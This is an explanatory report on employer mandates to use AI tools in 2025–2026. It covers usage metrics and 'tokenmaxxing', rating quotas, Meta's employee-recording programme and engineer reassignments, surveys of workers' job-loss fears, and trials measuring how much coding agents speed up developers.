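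Tim Seamans, Mimecast's vice-president of AI acceleration, told Stoller that employees who did not adopt what the company called an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated as under-delivering. VKTR reported that the New York software company Conductor rated its 250 employees on AI, from "role model" to "does not demonstrate", and used the same criterion in hiring.

### Dismissals at Coinbase

Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who did not take up AI tools (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*). The company had bought licences for two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and colleagues told him that getting every engineer started might take several quarters. He instead posted a message asking all of them to set up the tools by the end of the week, and told those who had not done so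 to attend a Saturday meeting and explain why. A few had just returned from trips, but others had no good reason, "and they got fired", he said.

Armstrong told engineers that they did not have to use the tools every day until they had received some training, so the people he fired had missed a deadline for getting started, not a usage quota. He did not say how many he had fired, and Coinbase did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions. He acknowledged that some people thought he was heavy-handed, but believed the episode had made the importance of AI clear. Fortune (2026) retold the story nine months later in an article about Coinbase laying off 14 per cent of its staff. Even a few dismissals can frighten many engineers, and Armstrong presumably wanted people to take notice when he talked about them in public.

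### Google's ratings and forced distribution

Most tech workers faced a less direct risk than the Coinbase engineers. Those who did not use AI could lose out to colleagues who did, even if no manager ordered them to use it. The size of this risk depends on whether an employer limits the number of good ratings.

Google introduced its performance review system, GRAD, in May 2022. According to Fortune (2022), staff receive one rating a year, from "transformative" through "outstanding", "significant" and "moderate" to "not enough" impact, and the company expected most of them to get the middle rating. The Information reported that managers were to place 6 per cent of employees, about 10,000 people, in the low group, up from 2 per cent under the previous system. TechRadar's *Google is overhauling its employee performance systems* added that the projected share in the top two ratings would fall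 from 27 to 22 per cent. That left about 72 per cent between the top two ratings and the low group.

The bottom two ratings counted as low. Managers had to hold a "support check-in" with an employee before giving either one, and an employee who did not improve could go on to a formal performance plan. Entrepreneur reported in 2022 that managers had to conduct a minimum number of these check-ins. Managers could also use low ratings to withhold bonuses and shares.

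The Alphabet Workers Union says on its campaign page that managers can give each rating only to a set percentage of workers. In its letter to Sundar Pichai, the union complains more cautiously that GRAD "encourages a particular distribution". Google has responded to the union that ratings reflect each person's role, not a forced distribution (Allwork.Space (2025)).

In a 2025 email about pay, Google told staff that it would increase the "ratings distribution guidance" it gives leaders for the "outstanding" rating, HR Grapevine (2025) reported. Google therefore tells leaders roughly how many people should receive at least some of the ratings, and the dispute is over how freely managers can depart from that guidance. The change also makes the 2022 percentages out of date for the top of the scale. Google planned to pay for the extra high ratings by slightly reducing bonuses and shares for people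 rated "significant" and "moderate", so employees were competing for a fixed pot of money even without strict quotas.

A strict quota for low ratings could create pressure to use AI. In an invented example, a manager must rate two of a team's 20 engineers low, judging them only by output. Without AI, each engineer completes between 95 and 105 units of work a year, and a coding agent raises anyone's output by a fifth.

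| Who uses the agent | Output of users | Output of non-users | Who is rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 95 to 105 | The two with the lowest output |
| 19 of the 20 | 114 to 126 | At most 105 | The non-user and the lowest user |
| All 20 | 114 to 126 | – | The two with the lowest output |

An engineer comes first if she is the only one of the 20 using the agent and last if she is the only one not using it, even if she was the best on the team before. Each engineer gets a better ranking by using the agent, whatever the others do. But once all 20 use it, the ranking is the same as at the start, and the same two people get low ratings. The engineers as a group are no safer than before, while the employer has a fifth more output without having made any rule about AI.

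Real teams are more complicated than this example. At Google's 2022 figure of 6 per cent, a team of 20 would have about one low rating, and a manager who is only following guidance might argue for none. AI does not help everyone equally, and managers consider more than output. The example also does not show who was actually dismissed. A low rating at Google leads first to a performance plan, and a company can cut a whole team whatever its members' ratings. Showing that engineers lost their jobs for avoiding AI would require comparing the AI use and ratings of those who left with those of the people who stayed. A lawsuit already concerns how Meta chose people for its layoffs.

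### How staff raised their numbers

People who know their employer is counting tokens can simply use more of them. By the spring of 2026, people were calling this "tokenmaxxing". It is an example of Goodhart's law, which Fortune quoted in an article on Amazon: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A Microsoft engineer who was fairly new to the company and worried about job security told Gergely about using AI unnecessarily to avoid appearing to use it too little, rather than to top a leaderboard. The engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, although getting answers this way took ten times longer. The engineer also had it build prototypes of features that nobody planned to develop and do tasks that would have been quicker by hand.

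Salesforce developers had agents build projects unrelated to their work. Many also checked what their colleagues were spending and aimed slightly above the average, which would keep rising if enough people did so. At Meta, some employees left agents running for hours to increase their usage totals, according to The Decoder, and one developer blamed careless AI-written code for some service failures.

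Executives still had reasons to welcome high token use. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens but was five to ten times more productive. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Bosworth's example concerns one exceptional engineer, and Huang's company sells the chips that process the tokens. A long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the company also wanted records of employees working with AI to help train its next coding model. This was a guess, though it would fit Meta's use of engineers' corrections to MetaCode.

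Anonymous interviews like these show that gaming happened, but not how much. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, measured it at a large medical-device company in China, using the full text of every query that employees sent to the company's AI assistant. Only 14.8 per cent of staff tried the assistant in its first month. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month. It gave a warning for the first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay, for repeated ones.

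In the month after the mandate, another 31.2 per cent of employees used the tool for the first time. But 12 per cent of users submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95 per cent submitted 220 or fewer. Use rose sharply as the monthly deadline approached. About 31 per cent of all queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

After three months the company lowered the target to 100. Some branches adopted the change immediately and others months later or not at all, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by about 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for around 90 per cent of the drop. Useful queries hardly changed. Sales staff, the only group whose individual results the researchers could see, sold 7 per cent more a month.

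This is the best evidence that a demanding usage target can waste employees' working time. It does not show that having no target would have been better still, because the company kept its mandate throughout and most staff had ignored the tool when it was optional. The employees were also using a chat assistant to find information, rather than a coding agent to write software. Token counts are probably even easier to inflate than query counts, because an agent can keep using tokens while its user does something else.

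### Spending caps and new measures

The cost of AI use gave employers a reason to limit it. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and capped employees' token spending in June. By mid-June, Meta and the telecoms company AT&T were also limiting use, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) noted that Claude Code had spread through Uber faster than the company had forecast. This is compatible with engineers finding the tool useful, so the overspending does not prove that they wasted the money.

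SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, considered the stories about Meta and Uber overstated and attributed them to poor incentives that it did not find at other organisations. It found that budgets had become normal, starting at $250 a month and reaching tens of thousands. Some employees were looking for ways to stretch their allowance. A cap reduces waste but does not remove the expectation to use AI, and engineers at Salesforce had both a minimum and a maximum.

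Shopify still tracks token use, but it renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people would not compete for first place. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off their access until they confirm the spending was intentional. Thawar also asks the highest spenders what they are building, which would make pointless use embarrassing to explain. Mimecast rewards employees for "the value they create", not for how much AI they use or how much time it saves them. Seamans said bonuses depend partly on company-wide results, though he thought employees could hardly reach the targets without AI.

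Amazon gave the fullest public response to the problem. In May 2026 it shut down Kirorank, an unofficial leaderboard built by an employee, after some staff ran agents on meaningless tasks to raise their ranking. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The company also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which Tilo described as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, rather than counting their tokens. This measure is harder to inflate with meaningless agent tasks, but it still doesn't count good work done without AI.

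The October memo told engineers that if AI did not help with their work, this was "a finding, not a failing", and that they should document the reasons and take them to their manager. Its signatories still kept the metrics because they had found that AI use correlated well with results. They attributed the correlation partly to teams that had embraced AI and become more productive, and partly to others falling behind. Such a correlation could also arise if Amazon's strongest teams were the quickest to adopt new tools.

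Amazon managers were expected to find out why the lightest tenth of AI users were not using it more, and whether the heaviest tenth were producing more in return (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). An engineer there who rarely uses AI can therefore defend that choice, but has to be ready to do so.

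## Why did workers connect required AI use with losing their jobs?

Even heavy use of AI did not make tech workers feel safe. In 2026, workers who spoke to reporters, signed petitions or wrote about their own layoffs connected AI tools with losing their jobs through four claims:

1. By using AI tools, or by letting the company record their work, employees show or teach their employer how to do without them.
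2. If AI makes each person faster, the employer can keep fewer people.
3. Anyone who refuses to use the tools becomes a likelier choice for dismissal.
4. Few other employers are hiring, so losing a job costs more than it used to, especially for workers on visas.

Few people made all four claims, and the evidence for them ranges from internal company documents to one side's word.

### Pressure from both sides

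The Google engineer Dan Freedman described to Bansal a "vice" of more work and a tool that "doesn't work". If the tool slows him down, using it means delivering less when leadership wants more. Working without it means ignoring leadership's instruction to use it, which might count against him in a review. Freedman connected this pressure with anxiety about losing a job that no longer felt meaningful. His complaint to Bansal was that the two demands were incompatible, not that AI would replace him.

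Refusing to use AI could carry a more obvious risk. A director of product in Segal and Rachitsky's survey described open threats, and the dismissals at Coinbase suggested that an employer might act on them. Where an employer uses a forced distribution of performance ratings, refusing can be risky even without a threat. Using AI may protect an employee from being dismissed for refusing, but not from losing their job if the company cuts their whole team.

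The job market made workers more afraid of losing their jobs. Freedman said that tech workers used to have several other jobs to choose from, which gave them a financial cushion, and that now "everything feels so much more fragile". Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia University, agreed that they feel much less secure than they did five or ten years ago. She told Bansal this was because companies have been laying people off since late 2022, and because AI companies' promises to automate programming have created what she called a "permission structure" for further cuts.

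Workers on visas may have to leave the country after a layoff, so they have a strong reason to comply with an AI mandate whatever they think of the tools. Their visa status, like the shortage of jobs, has little to do with AI. It makes any dismissal worse for them but doesn't make them more likely to be dismissed because of AI.

### The same work with fewer people

Whether faster work leads to smaller teams depends on what the employer plans to do with the time it saves, and employees seldom see those plans. If a coding agent lets each engineer produce 25 per cent more, four engineers can do the work of five. An employer that wants no extra output then no longer needs the fifth, but one that wants 25 per cent more still needs all five.

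Some of Meta's plans became public. Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* reported the findings of a Reuters investigation into Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior colleagues developed the project at a retreat in Hawaii in January 2026. They expected AI to take over much of the routine work of thousands of employees, with small teams of highly skilled people supervising it. In planning exercises, Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60 per cent. Gergely described an internal presentation in which teams of three to five people did the work of 10 to 20.

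Meta confirmed that the project existed and described it as a year-long effort to reduce costs, restructure teams and move people into priority work. It said that a 60 per cent reduction in some teams never meant cutting 60 per cent of the company, and that it had not carried out every scenario. The documents show that executives expected AI to let existing teams manage with far fewer people, which is the main thing the workers feared. Gergely went further, concluding that employees had been right to suspect that Meta's AI programme aimed to lay off as many of them as possible. The documents do not fully support that, because a team also shrinks when the company moves its members elsewhere, and Meta moved thousands.

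Stephanie Uchino-Beach lost her job looking after customers at a much smaller company, which sold software and lessons to schools. Uchino-Beach (2026) recalls in *How AI replaced me* that the company began a push to become "AI-first" at the end of 2025. Staff first had to run documents through Claude and use an AI notetaker in meetings. Later they also had to schedule AI tasks, generate slide decks with AI, and build their own AI dashboards and apps. In April 2026 the chief executive introduced an app he had made with AI, in which employees reported each week's results, obstacles and priorities. Later that year the company laid off 40 people, about a fifth of its workforce, and he told the remaining staff that it was "ultimately replacing these roles with AI".

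Uchino-Beach had noticed her managers trying to automate parts of her work, but she had not expected AI to replace the job entirely. Her account closely follows the workers' argument that required AI use leads to dismissal. However, it is one person's account, and she also mentions falling sales, unhappy customers and missed deadlines, any of which might have led to cuts without AI.

### Fearing a tool that does not work

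Freedman's complaint makes sense even though an AI tool that does not work cannot do an engineer's job. Employers decide how many people to keep based on what they expect AI to do, and they may find out too late that they expected too much.

Meta came close to doing this on a large scale. Its executives planned two rounds of layoffs, in May and November 2026, on the assumption that AI agents would take over much of the work. Internal data reportedly showed that the agents were not producing the expected gains. On 19 May, Zuckerberg dropped the November round, but Meta still laid off about 10 per cent of its staff the next day. Reuters could not establish why he changed his mind, and the company may have had other reasons for the May cuts. Still, Meta employees who doubted the agents that spring were apparently right, but they could still have lost their jobs.

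Uchino-Beach doubted that AI could do her own job because someone has to talk to teachers to find out whether a school district is satisfied. Software can count how often teachers open a set of lesson slides, but the counts would look the same in a district where teachers stopped opening them because they knew the lessons well and in one where they stopped because they did not care about the curriculum. Months after the layoffs, her former colleagues gave her the impression that the company was still unsure how AI would do this work.

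An employer may also cut jobs to pay for AI, regardless of how well the tools work. The Alphabet Workers Union mentioned this motive after the Meta layoffs. Finally, a tool that performs badly today may improve, particularly if the employer has its own staff teach it. Meta's employees had good reason to consider this, because the company told them it was recording their work for that purpose.

### Meta's recording of its employees' work

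In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a programme that recorded employees' computer use to train AI models. Its software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screen snapshots on the work computers of staff in the United States, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta had started the programme in its AI unit earlier in the year. When an engineering manager asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, answered that there was "no option" to do so on a company laptop (Conley, 2026).

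Meta said it wanted to teach AI agents how people operate computers. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Our models need real examples of how people actually use them." Meta told staff that its models were good at research and coding but still struggled with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. This is technically plausible, because AI companies can train models on huge quantities of published text and code, but people do not normally publish records of their clicks as they fill in a form.

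In a memo quoted in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), Bosworth also told staff that he looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees "direct, review and help them improve". He did not say how many employees the company would need for that role.

On 19 May, the day before the layoffs, the labour-focused media outlet More Perfect Union released a leaked recording in which Zuckerberg appears to explain the programme to staff. He says that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things". He argues that Meta's employees are significantly more intelligent on average than the people a company could otherwise get for such tasks. By learning from how they build tools and solve problems, Meta's models would improve at coding faster than those of competitors without thousands of strong engineers. He also assures staff that nobody is looking at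 what they do on their computers and that Meta is not using the data for surveillance or to track performance.

*Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* (Harvey, 2026) lists the programs Zuckerberg mentions, including Gmail, Google's chat service and VSCode, where most engineers write code. NDTV could not verify that the audio was real, but its content is consistent with Meta's public explanation of MCI. It also gives a reason for recording Meta's own staff in particular, which is that they are good at their jobs.

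Employees had begun to protest openly a week earlier. On 12 May they put up flyers in at least five US offices, including in meeting rooms, on vending machines and in toilets. In one line, they asked colleagues whether they wanted to be part of an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta employees protest tracking software as layoffs loom* (2026). The flyers directed readers to a petition against MCI and cited the National Labor Relations Act, the US law that protects employees who organise to improve their working conditions. Mack Ward, a software engineer, encouraged people to sign in an internal post that more than 2,000 colleagues liked. He compared AI to a freight train but thought it was "not too late to pump the brakes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026).

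The petition had more than 1,000 signatures by the day of the layoffs, over 1,600 by mid-June and over 1,800 by September. The June figure is about 2 per cent of the 78,000 people who worked at Meta before the cuts, although the company was recording only its US staff. Some employees feared Meta would use the data to build AI that could replace them. Others worried the software would capture passwords, credit card details or immigration documents. In *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears*, one employee said that many technical staff were open to improving Meta's models, but that the tracking "was forced on us, there was no consent". The signatures show opposition to MCI, only some of which came from a fear of replacement.

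On 2 June Stephane Kasriel, a vice-president in the division that builds Meta's AI models, announced in a memo that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). Only a narrower group could opt out altogether (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*). The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* called the concession "a pause button rather than an off switch". Opponents still wanted Meta to scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever". A half-hour pause lets someone fill in a tax form in private, but it does not help an employee who fears training a replacement, because Meta would still record nearly all of that person's ordinary work.

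Meta suspended MCI on 22 June, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data it had collected. The data reportedly included private conversations, performance data, and tax and medical information (TechRadar, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*). Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the company had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly (*Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*). In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned.

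Meta has confirmed that it recorded its staff, that they could not refuse at first, and that it wanted the data to train agents for everyday computer work. Nobody has shown that the data helped to replace anyone. Meta has not explained whether it trained any models on the recordings, and Token Runner found that published accounts contradict each other. Most of the US staff who lost their jobs on 20 May had worked under MCI for only about a month, which is very little time to collect the data, train a model and hand their work over to it. The fear of being replaced makes more sense as a fear of later layoffs.

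Recording people's work is also different from requiring them to use AI. MCI recorded employees whether they did everything by hand or ran coding agents all day, so they could not escape recording by avoiding AI. An engineer elsewhere who uses a coding agent under an AI mandate does not necessarily help to train one, since that depends on what the employer and the AI company record and what they do with it. An employer can still learn from ordinary use which tasks staff hand over to AI and how much of the result they keep, and this may help it decide which jobs to cut. Meta combined recording with required AI use when it asked engineers to correct MetaCode's mistakes to improve its next model.

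### The "draft" at Meta and the claim at Oracle

Meta also moved people into jobs mainly meant to improve its AI. In April Maher Saba wrote in a memo that the company was selecting top software engineers for his new Applied AI organisation, according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). The transfers were part of a reorganisation ahead of the layoffs. Meta enlisted hundreds more people in May, and some employees began to call the transfers a "draft". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the team had around 2,000 people shortly before the layoffs. The State of AI later reported that the draft had moved roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers. The team probably grew between the two counts, since Meta told staff on 18 May that it would reassign another 7,000 people to AI projects.

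The new team's job was to produce coding puzzles and other problems that Meta's models could not yet solve. Some members described the work as data labelling. Four employees said that the team would also use the MCI recordings to build AI tools. Conley described the people who joined as volunteers, but Meta had told managers in an email that participation was not optional. According to The State of AI, staff had to join or leave the company.

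The draft is strong evidence that Meta had engineers teach AI to do engineering, and that many of them had no real choice. It is weaker evidence that teaching AI leads to people losing their jobs, because the work protected them in the short term: Meta promised that those who joined the team would be safe from the May layoffs. Even so, one employee evidently disliked the work more than the prospect of losing the job, and wrote in an internal chat, "Getting drafted, can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?"

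In June, Bosworth admitted that Meta had done an "atrocious job" of introducing the reorganisation, Tech Brew's *Meta's move-fast-and-break-morale era* reported. Meta also told staff it would now "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to help train the models.

Former employees of the software company Oracle claim that it used them to train AI systems before firing them, according to Bansal. Oracle did not respond to her request for comment. Her article does not identify the systems or the tasks, and it cites no memo or recording like those that emerged from Meta. More than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off signed a letter in April, but the letter asked for higher severance and longer healthcare, so signing it was not a claim to have trained AI. The allegation may well be true, but it has not yet been proven. Even if the workers did train AI, that would not show that the AI then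 took over their work.

### Which claims can hold together

The claim that workers teach AI to do their jobs fits well with the claim that companies will keep fewer people, because the more agents learn from staff, the more work each remaining employee can supervise. The shortage of other jobs is compatible with any of the claims, since it affects only how much a layoff harms the worker.

Workers can be justified in fearing both that using AI will bring layoffs closer and that refusing to use it will get them dismissed, because the first risk concerns the whole workforce and the second the individual. An engineer who refuses alone puts her own job at risk immediately and has almost no effect on how quickly the company learns to manage with fewer engineers. If thousands refused together, the company would learn much less and could hardly dismiss them all. As under a rating quota, each engineer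 has a reason to do something that all of them might prefer nobody did. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it helps explain why Meta's employees organised a petition, since individuals could achieve little by quietly resisting.

Workers can't easily argue both that AI tools don't work and that they make everyone so fast that the company needs fewer people. Only one of these claims can be true of the same task at the same time, though different workers may each be right about their own work. For example, a coding agent can help someone who is building a new website and slow down someone who maintains a complicated old system. An engineer who thinks the tools are useless for her own job can still fear a layoff, but only because of what her employer believes about AI or wants to spend on it.

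### Do people who use AI more fear more for their jobs?

If workers learn from using AI tools that their employer could do without them, the heaviest users should be the most afraid. *Workers That Use AI are More Concerned it Will Take Over Jobs* (Larkin, 2026) reported in July that heavy AI users were about 10 percentage points more likely than light users to worry about their own jobs. The figure comes from *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank. George Ford, the center's chief economist, analysed answers from about 5,100 employed Americans to a Pew Research Center survey. Pew had asked whether AI would have a major, minor or no impact over the next 20 years on workers generally and on the respondents themselves.

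| What respondents expected for workers generally | Light users expecting a major impact on themselves | Heavy users expecting a major impact on themselves |
|---|---|---|
| A major impact | 49% | 59% |
| A minor impact or none | 9% | 9% |

The 10-point gap exists only among people who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally. They made up about 71 per cent of the sample, so the gap across all workers would be closer to seven or eight points.

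The survey is also a poor guide to AI mandates in 2026. Pew carried it out between 12 and 18 December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The questionnaire asked people for their impression of how often they "interact with" AI, without mentioning work (Pew Research Center, 2023). Ford counted anyone who answered "several times a day" or more as a heavy user, which came to 35 per cent of the sample. At that early date, many of them were probably thinking of voice assistants or online recommendations. A "major impact" also doesn't have to mean losing a job. Ford treats that answer as a sign of concern, but someone who expected AI to make her far more productive could have given it too.

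Ford reweighted the light users so that as a group they matched the heavy users in age, income, education, industry and other characteristics, and the gap remained. This method cannot remove differences that Pew did not record. Ford acknowledges that people who already connect AI with their own work may use it more for that reason, in which case the concern came before the heavier use. He also could not fully separate the effect of using AI from the effect of having a job that AI can do more easily.

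More recent surveys asked directly about losing a job. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys of about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. People who used generative AI at work estimated, on average, a 25 per cent chance of losing their job to it within two years, compared with 18 per cent among non-users. The comparison is slightly rough because the researchers asked non-users this question only in the final round. Among users with similar occupations and backgrounds, those who used it for ten more hours a week gave estimates 3.2 percentage points higher on average.

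Fear also varied with how people used AI. Of the more fearful half of users, 17 per cent used it for programming and 34 per cent for writing, compared with 13 and 49 per cent of the less fearful half. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people become afraid when they watch AI do a central part of their job, and are less afraid when it only helps them draft things. They found no matching rise in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, and leave open whether workers are foreseeing job losses or misreading their own experience.

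Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that, in most rounds of Gallup's surveys from 2023 to early 2026, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think that technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Only 3 to 4 per cent of all workers were this worried. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points smaller among people who felt most respected at work, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. This suggests that seeing what AI can do is not enough by itself to frighten people. The surveys also count against the idea that workers fear AI mainly because they are unfamiliar with it, since frequent users would then be the least worried.

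Gallup also followed the same people over time, which rules out fixed differences between them, such as an anxious personality. It does not rule out events that change both use and fear, as an AI mandate can. Suppose a company that is preparing layoffs orders everyone to use coding agents. Use rises because of the order, and fear rises because of the expected layoffs. Heavy users there would then report more fear than light users elsewhere, even if using the agents had frightened nobody. To isolate the effect of use, researchers would need a company that chose more or less at random which employees had to use the tools and otherwise treated them all alike.

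## Did the required tools make the work faster?

Dan Freedman complained that the AI tool Google wanted him to use did not work. That complaint had good support among experienced engineers in early 2025, but it is much weaker as a general claim about the coding agents of late 2026. Another complaint, that the tools added to the workload, has held up better because engineers who produce code faster also have more code to check.

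### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

The best-known evidence that AI could waste an engineer's time comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

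Each developer listed tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random which tasks the developer could use AI for. On those tasks, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review. They had defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so they could not make AI look productive by splitting one task into several or writing longer code.

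Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

This mistake weakens much of the evidence on both sides of the dispute over AI mandates. If experienced developers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, neither an enthusiastic staff survey nor an engineer's frustration proves that a tool saves or wastes time. In May, METR (2026) gave a similar warning about its own survey on AI and working speed, noting that people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

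The screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said it performed poorly on large, complicated projects and lacked the knowledge of unwritten conventions that they had built up over the years.

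Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time. Earlier experiments had found gains. The often repeated claim that AI makes developers 55 per cent faster comes from an exercise in which GitHub had 95 developers build a simple web server, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. A larger field experiment at three organisations found a gain about half that size, and less experienced developers benefited most. So in 2025 the engineers who knew their code well had the best grounds for complaint. Freedman, with 14 years at Google, is probably closer to that group than to the developers in GitHub's exercise.

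### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, AI appeared to speed up the work. When they could use it, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time (with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

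METR considered even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, between 30 and 50 per cent withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI but would take 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

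Measuring time had also become harder, because developers can work on something else while a coding agent runs and may not know afterwards how much time each task took.

METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals also suggest that many developers valued the tools highly, though not necessarily because they worked faster. Some participants in the first trial said that AI made their work take less effort.

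### What coding agents could do by late 2026

The models in the 2025 trial are now several generations old. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimates of the task length at which AI models succeed half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In March 2025, during the first trial, that length was about an hour, while the developers' tasks took two hours on average. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

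A complaint that was true of a tool in 2025 can therefore be out of date, even if it accurately describes the engineer's experience. Low reliability was one likely cause of the slowdown, and the one that better models address most directly. An agent that can run tests and correct its own mistakes also leaves less for the engineer to clean up. Problems caused by an old project's unwritten conventions are harder to fix, because a model cannot learn those conventions from published code.

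The models also remained weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not find any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Engineers spend part of their week on similarly open questions, such as what a customer's vague request means or whether a feature is worth building. Employers have good evidence that AI will speed up coding, but much less that it will speed up the whole job by the same amount.

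Not every engineer can use the best tool on the market. Google told its software engineers to write code with its own products but let some staff at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's Claude Code, probably because Google had no real alternative of its own, according to The Decoder. Freedman could therefore have been right about the tool he had in June 2026, even if a competitor's agent would have helped him.

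### Do better models get more work done?

The newest studies mostly compare one AI model with another, because so few developers now work without AI. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave each participant eight hours to speed up the same program for training an AI model. It randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

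*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found no such gain in everyday programming. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to it for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of fixing software problems. Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the ban, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Because the government imposed the change, the results did not depend on which developers chose to switch.

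Hua measured finished work by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone then accepts ("merges") or rejects. When the developers had access to Fable 5, the share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher than during the ban. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher, so the difference could easily be chance. Hua also found that developers who upgraded from one Claude model to the next merged 2.4 per cent more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9 per cent fewer to 10.2 per cent more. Their code failed automated checks about as often as before.

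The merge rate had little room to rise because developers in the study already got more than 90 per cent of their pull requests merged. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, developers had merged 95 per cent of the changes themselves. Better code might make more difference at a company where a colleague has to approve it. Hua also could not see how long anyone worked, so a developer who finished the same number of changes in less time would show no gain.

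Both results can be right. METR set a difficult problem on which a better model could keep improving the score. Hua's developers were doing their ordinary work, and Hua suspects that they mostly gave their agents tasks that the older models could already do. If so, buying the newest model may do little for an employer's output unless staff also have harder work to give it. Neither study shows how much faster engineers are with AI than without it.

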